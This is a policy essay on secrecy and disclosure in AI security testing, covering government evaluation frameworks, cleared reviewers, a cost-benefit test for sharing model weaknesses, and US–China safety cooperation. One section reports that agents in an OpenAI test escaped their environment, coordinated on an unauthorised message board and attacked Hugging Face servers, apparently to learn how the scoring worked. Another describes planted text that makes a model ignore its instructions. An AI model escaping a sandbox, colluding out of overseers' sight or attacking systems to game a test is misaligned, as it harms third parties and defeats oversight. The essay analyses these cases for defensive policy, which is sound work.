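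The senators also argued that unpredictable rules will drive customers to Chinese models. As part of their evidence, they cited the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. That is a good argument against clumsy refusals, but publishing the framework would not have changed how the models behaved.

Congress had a more practical reason to want the documents, because it had to decide whether to extend a legal protection that GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws set up under EO 14409, depends on. The protection, which shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, was due to lapse on 30 September. A senior official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. According to Protect Democracy, legislators had to make the decision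 without having seen the terms on which companies take part.

Twenty-eight organisations asked the president on 9 September to release the framework, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets, to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public.

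Hickok compares the scheme with drug approval and car testing, where some mix of published criteria, public consultation and records lets outsiders check the decision. A drug company can keep its manufacturing process secret while everyone knows what its trials had to show. The comparison is weak for the test questions, because enemies may study them for gaps, which is not a concern with cars and drugs. It works much better for the procedure. The order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress, so when Sam Altman called OpenAI's review "productive", nobody outside could tell whether the NSA agreed.

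### The Hugging Face reports

In July 2026, models in an internal test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Americans for Responsible Innovation soon helped organise another letter, ARI (2026), which called for an investigation into how the breach happened and whether existing safeguards had been adequate. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on much the same questions.

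OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI systems, to investigate, and they published their own analysis the same day. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

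Any company that runs many agents at once could use these findings. A tester who had secured each agent's internet connection might never have thought to stop the agents from leaving messages for each other. If the agents attacked to understand the scoring, testers also need to protect the scoring program and watch for attempts to reach it. OpenAI explained why its safeguards had failed and listed its planned changes, including tighter limits on internet access, isolated test environments and closer monitoring. Other developers could copy or criticise the changes before OpenAI had finished making them.

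The disclosure gave readers only a reconstruction by investigators whom OpenAI had chosen, based on transcripts it had given them. For about six weeks the public had only an outline of what had happened. Some of that delay was useful, because raw transcripts of a successful attack could serve as instructions for another one, and investigators need time to identify the steps that matter. OpenAI also had little chance of keeping quiet, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

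Protect Democracy contrasts these reports with the government's silence. It argues that companies trying to prevent another such attack cannot know whether the federal review tests for this kind of failure, or whether their new safeguards conflict with federal requirements. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, because a report on an attack describes weaknesses that the company is already fixing, whereas a test has to work again on the next model. But officials could have said, without revealing the test questions, whether the review covers models that escape from a test.

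### The 1985 rule on open research

American policy already has a rule about when the government may keep research secret. President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government must classify the work, and it may not impose lesser restrictions unless a statute provides for them.

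The directive, like the arms-export rules, defines "fundamental research" as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so it does not cover the tests a company pays for and runs on its own products. OpenAI would not have broken this rule by publishing nothing about its agents. The directive also gives no one a right to see the NSA's tests, which are government assessments of commercial products.

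A university team that uses a DARPA grant to study how models hide their objectives can normally publish its work unless the government classifies it. But the directive does not stop the team from signing a contract that requires the funder's approval to publish, and research under such terms may no longer count as fundamental. Researchers therefore need to read the publication clause before they accept a grant.

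NSDD-189 was meant to prevent university research from being kept secret without formal classification. The same thinking applies to the framework, although it is not research. Formal classification makes someone accountable, because an official has to identify who made the decision, give a reason and say when the secrecy should end. In August the framework was apparently unclassified but unavailable, so nobody had to do any of this.

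### Between full publication and full secrecy

Officials could begin by publishing an annual summary of how many models the NSA had examined, how many had crossed the threshold, and what kinds of attack it had tested. UK AISI went further when it published scores, costs and known errors from Zero Energy. An agency that writes its own summary will choose what to include, but later events can still show a published claim to be wrong. If the NSA reported that a model was below the threshold and the model then hacked a bank, Congress would know to question that finding.

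Delayed release works well for individual flaws. CAISI told OpenAI privately about the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them, and the public learned about them later. A delay is less useful for general rules, because developers release new models every few weeks or months. A buyer gains little from reading in March how officials judged a model that its developer replaced in January. Researchers trying to improve the method could still learn from the late release. The release date has to be fixed in advance, though, or officials can keep extending the delay.

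Liu proposes outside reviewers with security clearance. The Pentagon would assign the testing to a federally funded research centre, such as MITRE's security centre or MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The centre would run the classified tests in a secure environment, keep full logs and report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. According to the Federation of American Scientists, policymakers should budget $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

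These centres exist partly to provide independent advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies. Their contracts limit outside work, so a developer could not get a better result by offering them business. But Liu's reviewers would depend on the Pentagon for money, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They would be well placed to find a technical mistake, but would find it hard to complain in public about their sponsor. A House bill from July would make reviewers more independent of the Pentagon. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that six members from both parties want independent auditors, accredited by the Commerce Department, to examine the most powerful models.

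In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device that let the authorities decode conversations. The NSA kept the chip's cipher secret but let five cleared outside experts study it, and they reported that it was sound. The next year Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher who had a test device but not the secret design, showed that users could block the authorities' access. The experts may well have been right about the cipher, but the flaw was in another part of the system. Cleared reviewers can check only what an agency shows them, so the public still needs enough information to look for flaws elsewhere.

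Liu's other proposal is easier to carry out. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, would publish criteria for trusted partners after a public consultation. The published criteria would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. They would depend on what an organisation does, so a company that runs a power grid might qualify whether or not it had contacts in Washington. Liu cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 without clear rules for membership. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and CISA's advisers later told the agency to explain how others could join.

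Officials could also publish their methods and keep the test questions secret. They could say how many tasks a model faces, how many attempts it gets, whether its safeguards are on and how the testers score a partial success. Outside researchers could then debate whether ten attempts are enough, or how well the results of a test without human defenders apply to a real company. They could not spot flawed questions, so cleared reviewers would still have to check the questions themselves. Too much detail about the method would reveal which kinds of attack the test leaves out, so officials might have to describe the kinds it covers in broad terms.

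Secret test questions do not stay secret forever. If testers use a model on its developer's computers, the developer may be able to read every question in its logs and train the next version on them. To guard against this, the NSA would have to run the model on computers it controls or keep writing new questions. It could then publish retired questions after the flaws in them had been fixed, which would let outsiders check at least the old tests.

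## How much should be shared, and with whom?

A researcher who does not want to publish a finding can still share it with a few people. Whether she should depends on what they already know, what they could do with the finding, and whether anyone can fix the problem it reveals. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines these questions for publication, where authors cannot choose their readers. With a few changes, the same reasoning applies to a briefing for a single defence ministry.

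### When disclosure helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing model from OpenAI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. The critics said attackers would build such models anyway, defenders needed to study them, and secrecy gave little protection. Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments often hold for software flaws but not automatically for AI.

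A paper doesn't help attackers or defenders who would have learned the same thing without it. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers, so they may well discover a danger to their own platforms before anyone publishes it. A warning is also redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse, but valuable when it has many hidden weaknesses. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same result. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

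Someone also has to be able to use the finding. The people who gain most can apply it but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what the researcher releases. A difficult scientific insight helps experts, finished code helps people who could not have written it, and a model's weights help anyone who could not afford to train one. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help others learn to detect such articles. When the team filtered Grover's output through its own detector, the articles that got past were harder to catch. This is a reason not to give the detector to everyone.

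Disclosure helps defenders only if a fix exists and reaches the people who need it. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks and send out the repair over the internet. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only simple and complete remedy he knew of was to give up master keys, so someone would have had to change the locks building by building. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a centrifuge design in the 1960s would have helped a country make a bomb but would not have helped its neighbour build better shelters.

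Many misuses of AI are as hard to fix as the master keys. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, which a software update cannot change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

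Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before models could find flaws in ordinary software, which is now one of the main worries. Developers can repair such flaws, so defenders have more to gain from hearing about them than about fake voices, provided they can act quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe focused mostly on deliberate misuse, but they suggest in an appendix that similar reasoning applies to careless users, who may matter just as much in an army. Warning careless users is easier to justify, because an officer who would misuse a model only by accident has good reason to listen.

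### Choosing the recipient

A defence ministry may employ both attackers and defenders, so a researcher who briefs it has to estimate how much the whole organisation would gain.

Sharing details of a model's flaws may add the most risk when the recipient is an agency or contractor with competent hackers but no AI laboratory. A small ministry with no AI specialists could follow a rule about when to distrust a model but could not turn a technical paper into an attack. The most powerful agencies could discover many flaws themselves, so telling them may add less risk. Unreleased products are an exception, because even the largest agency may not know how they work.

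A user who is told about a flaw can also do less about it than the developer can. If a researcher tells an air force about a flaw in a commercial chatbot, the air force can protect only its own staff, while the developer can repair the service for everyone. But with an open-weight model, each user has to install the corrected version, so contacting the largest users directly may be the fastest way to protect them.

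### A simple test

A researcher can put these considerations into one comparison. She should share if

a × B > m × H + l × K

On the left, *a* is the added chance that sharing prevents a failure, and *B* is the size of the harm that would be avoided. On the right, *m* is the added chance that the recipient uses the knowledge harmfully, and *H* is the size of that harm. The added chance of a harmful leak to a third party is *l*, and *K* is the size of the harm the leak would do.

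Each of the three chances is the increase caused by sharing. If a ministry has a 30% chance of catching a failure without a course and a 40% chance after one, *a* is 0.10. An agency that already knows the material has an *m* of about zero, however badly it behaves. The test simplifies Shevlane and Dafoe's account, which contains no numbers, and adds the leak because a briefing is supposed to stay with its audience.

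Suppose a defence ministry plans to use a language model to summarise intelligence reports. It asks a researcher for a two-day course on how such models fail. It also wants the details of a weakness she discovered, a kind of text that makes this model ignore its instructions. A planted document containing such text could make the model leave a warning out of its summary. The same trick would work against hospitals, newspapers and foreign ministries that use the model.

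In this invented example, preventing the ministry's failure is worth 100 units and a harmful use by the ministry costs 150:

| What she shares | Benefit (a × B) | Harmful use (m × H) | Leak (l × K) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course on model failures | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 | 10 against 1.7: share |
| Weakness, before a fix | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0.15 × 150 = 22.5 | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 20 against 32.5: do not share |
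| Weakness, after a fix | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.03 × 150 = 4.5 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 10 against 5.5: share |

The details would help the ministry most before the fix, but they would also work in attacks on everyone else who uses the model. The fix protects the ministry without any briefing, so the benefit of the details falls by half. They still help the ministry's testers look for similar weaknesses. Misuse and leaks do much less damage after the fix because most possible victims have updated their software.

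The numbers are illustrative, and nobody could measure the real ones precisely, but they help identify which estimate the decision depends on. After the fix, the answer changes from "share" to "do not share" if *m* rises above 0.06, which is only twice the assumed value. No researcher can reliably tell a ministry with a 3% chance of misuse from one with a 6% chance, so that answer is weak. For the course, *m* would have to be more than six times the assumed value before the answer changed, so she can give it with some confidence.

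The researcher has options besides sharing everything or nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing all the available forms of disclosure. While the developer works on the fix, the researcher could tell the ministry that documents from outside can mislead the model and that a person should read them too. This warning would give the ministry much of the protection while giving its hackers almost nothing they could use.

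Righetti and Boulanin offer robotics researchers a cruder tool, in which they rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiply the two. A high-scoring project needs drastic changes, and a low-scoring one may need none. People who distrust invented percentages may prefer this, but it hides differences of scale. An unlikely catastrophe and a very likely nuisance both score 3, even if the catastrophe would do ten thousand times as much damage. Righetti and Boulanin weigh the benefits separately, and they want people with different interests to take part because a technology's makers and its possible victims will judge it differently. The same advice applies to the test above, because a researcher who fills in the numbers alone, after the ministry has offered her a fee, will probably put *m* too low.

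The test leaves out complicity. She may reasonably refuse to help with a wrong even when helping would do more good than harm, just as a doctor may refuse to assist at a torture session even if the victim would be hurt worse without him. The test also cannot determine which uses count as harmful. If a ministry used the weakness to read an enemy's messages, the ministry and the enemy would disagree about whether that was a benefit or a harm.

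### Defaults for six kinds of knowledge

Most researchers who receive an invitation will not estimate six quantities before they answer. A default for each kind of safety knowledge would save them the trouble in ordinary cases. These defaults apply the reasoning above, together with what happens to knowledge after it leaves the researcher's hands:

| Kind of knowledge | Default recipient | Conditions | What would change the default |
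|---|---|---|---|
| General awareness of risks | Anyone, including armed forces | Publish the slides and say who paid | The audience's unit has links to unlawful attacks |
| Evaluation results | The public, with more detail for those who use the product | State the test's limits; delay details that point to unfixed flaws | Attackers could act on the result and defenders could not |
| Evaluation methods and test sets | Methods for everyone; dangerous test questions for official testers and cleared reviewers | Where possible, run the test for the recipient without handing over the questions | The questions are retired, or the recipient wants them to train an attacking model |
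| Safeguards and training methods | Published work for everyone; unpublished details for developers and official safeguard testers | Agree on the purpose in writing; give no help with removing restraints for targeting or surveillance | The method mainly detects deception and the researcher may publish it |
| Unpublished weaknesses | The developer | Set a date for publication; warn exposed users without giving the method | A fix is in use, the developer will not act, or attackers already know |
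| Tacit skill | People who test a named system for safety | Know the system's purpose; keep the right to publish and to leave | The purpose changes, or the host will not name the system |

A researcher can seldom enforce these conditions, but the host's response to them still helps her decide.

Training methods are the hardest to decide on, because a more obedient model is easier both to restrain and to use in an attack. If the researcher withholds a method by default, an army that trains its own model may end up with a weapon that is harder to control. Publishing it would let outsiders study it, but would also give it to every other army. Caution seems right for methods that mainly increase obedience, because she cannot take them back once she has shared them.

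The default for disclosing weaknesses comes from computer security, and it works only if the developer can repair the fault. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped recreate GPT-2 as a student, told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers often wait only about a month before they publish a software flaw. A language model may need retraining, and the retrained model may still be vulnerable to a slightly different attack. If the researcher waits for a complete fix, she may wait for years while the ministry keeps trusting the model. A fixed publication date gives the developer a reason to hurry, and the researcher can still leave out the exact wording of the attack when she publishes.

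### Sharing with allies

Allied armies have a stronger claim to safety knowledge than most foreign recipients because they fight together. If one army feeds a bad summary into a shared plan, soldiers from the other may die. Stanley-Lockman also warns that if some countries set a higher standard for the AI they will use in a joint operation, their partners may think those countries are avoiding their share of the risk to life.

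In 2021 Stanley-Lockman thought the Pentagon could learn from its allies about military AI ethics as well as teach them. Of the six allies she studied, France and Australia had set out the most detailed public views. The United Kingdom and Canada had published less, and Germany and the Netherlands were just beginning. She saw NATO and the AI Partnership for Defense, a group led by what was then the Pentagon's AI centre, as established places to share knowledge. Her findings are five years old, but her reason for sharing has grown stronger as more armies have bought language models.

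An ally without its own testers gains more from a briefing than a large agency does, so *a* is high. But a friendly government could still use better surveillance software against its own journalists, and each ally has contractors who may lose what they receive. Test results and methods are therefore easier to share with allies than details of unfixed weaknesses. If two allies use the same flawed model, the one that knows about the flaw can at least tell the other which tasks not to use it for.

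### Nuclear locks and Soviet generals

Sometimes a country is safer if its enemy has better safety equipment. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) takes the case from Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) and gives two reasons why the sharing was possible. Both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

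Some AI safety measures resemble those locks. An instruction that makes an agent stop when no human answers can protect people in other countries, and an engineer can explain it in one sentence. Software that will not release a drone's weapon without a commander's signed order might also qualify, if its designers could describe it without describing the drone. Training a model to follow orders more dependably does not qualify, because it improves the weapon as well as the restraint and takes a lot of skill to explain. Even a good lock could add risk, because a government that trusts its locks may be willing to keep more weapons ready for use.

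*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* similarly argues that each country might sensibly insist that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons, even though it does not trust those people. The example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles. Americans had good reason to want a Soviet officer on duty who understood that the system could be wrong, and they would have the same reason to want a Chinese or Russian officer who uses a language model today to understand that it can be wrong.

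### Which methods can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a way into shared software. They apply the list to four kinds of work and judge shared protocols and methods of verifying claims about an AI system to be less challenging than the other two.

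Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should report it without showing each other their models. The main danger is political, because countries try to write international standards that favour their own companies.

Verification lets one side check a claim, such as how much computing power a data centre used for training, without learning everything else about the site. The Open Skies Treaty, a model for this, let its members fly over each other's territory with approved sensors but limited the sensors' resolution. An inspector could still notice how a data centre's guards and locks work, and a rival that helped design the checking software might hide a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying people who find faults in it.

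Testing is riskier to share. To measure what a dangerous model can do, testers use techniques that bring out its best performance, and those techniques can directly improve a rival's model. The instruction to "think step by step" began as one such technique and significantly raised scores on many tasks. A test of hacking ability may also reveal which parts of a country's infrastructure its officials worry about. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk, and rivals may need each other's help to run them in many languages. Sharing infrastructure, such as a joint computing centre, is difficult because a partner could use the machines to build a weapon.

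These are reasoned judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. There is plenty of experience of cooperation outside government, though. In 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. The American and Chinese governments have worked together far less.

### The United States and China try it

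At talks on AI in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed the large American delegation's worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". That November, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The new Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in spring 2026.

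In September the U.S. and Chinese presidents agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them only to "exchange views on risks and benefits", which is much easier than exchanging methods.

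The incident channel fits Bucknall and colleagues' advice because it is a protocol. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Rivals have good reason to share information about such incidents, because a government that receives no explanation may mistake a runaway agent for an attack.

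In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Whether this is wise depends on what the officials exchange. They could safely advise each other to test a model in every language its users speak, or to repeat each question many times. Sharing the questions in the NSA's hacking test would be riskier, and the US government will not show those even to American developers.

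Sharing some safety measures, such as the nuclear locks, makes the sharer safer even if the rival breaks every other promise. The objections that lead some critics to reject arms control with a rival do not apply to sharing of this kind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports those objections: a country that opens itself to inspection may reveal weaknesses, and an agreement may upset a balance of power that had prevented war. Treaties can also be hard to verify. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because so much biology has peaceful uses, and software is even harder to inspect. These are strong objections to relying on a treaty that nobody can check.

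### From full engagement to refusal

The White House has taken the position closest to full engagement, with orders on adopting, testing and steering AI. Elbaum and Panter also favour engagement, but for the narrower purpose of helping staff officers use language models safely.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for contact with defence officials so that governments can agree on limits. It cites the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists worked to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics. This kind of engagement requires far less dangerous knowledge than the White House's kind, because a negotiator has to understand how a model fails but not how to train one.

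Righetti and Boulanin take a middle position. They think closing research indiscriminately would be very damaging, but want robotics researchers to assess risks, restrict the most dangerous material and agree on red lines. Shevlane and Dafoe are more doubtful about publication, but would allow researchers to share some findings with other scientists only. Khlaaf and Myers West object less to contact with armies than to the looser idea of safety that armies might adopt as a result.

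Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia advise refusal. They object to taking part, so they would probably not change their minds if *m* turned out to be 0.02 instead of 0.10.

Evidence could settle some of the disagreement among the others. A successful trial of officer training would strengthen the case for teaching, while a documented attack based on a confidential briefing would support caution.

The positions differ least over the course on model failures. Khlaaf and Myers West could support it if the lecturer explained what the tests leave out, and Righetti and Boulanin's proposals begin with education. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia could decline to give the course and instead publish the slides, from which the ministry would learn nearly as much.
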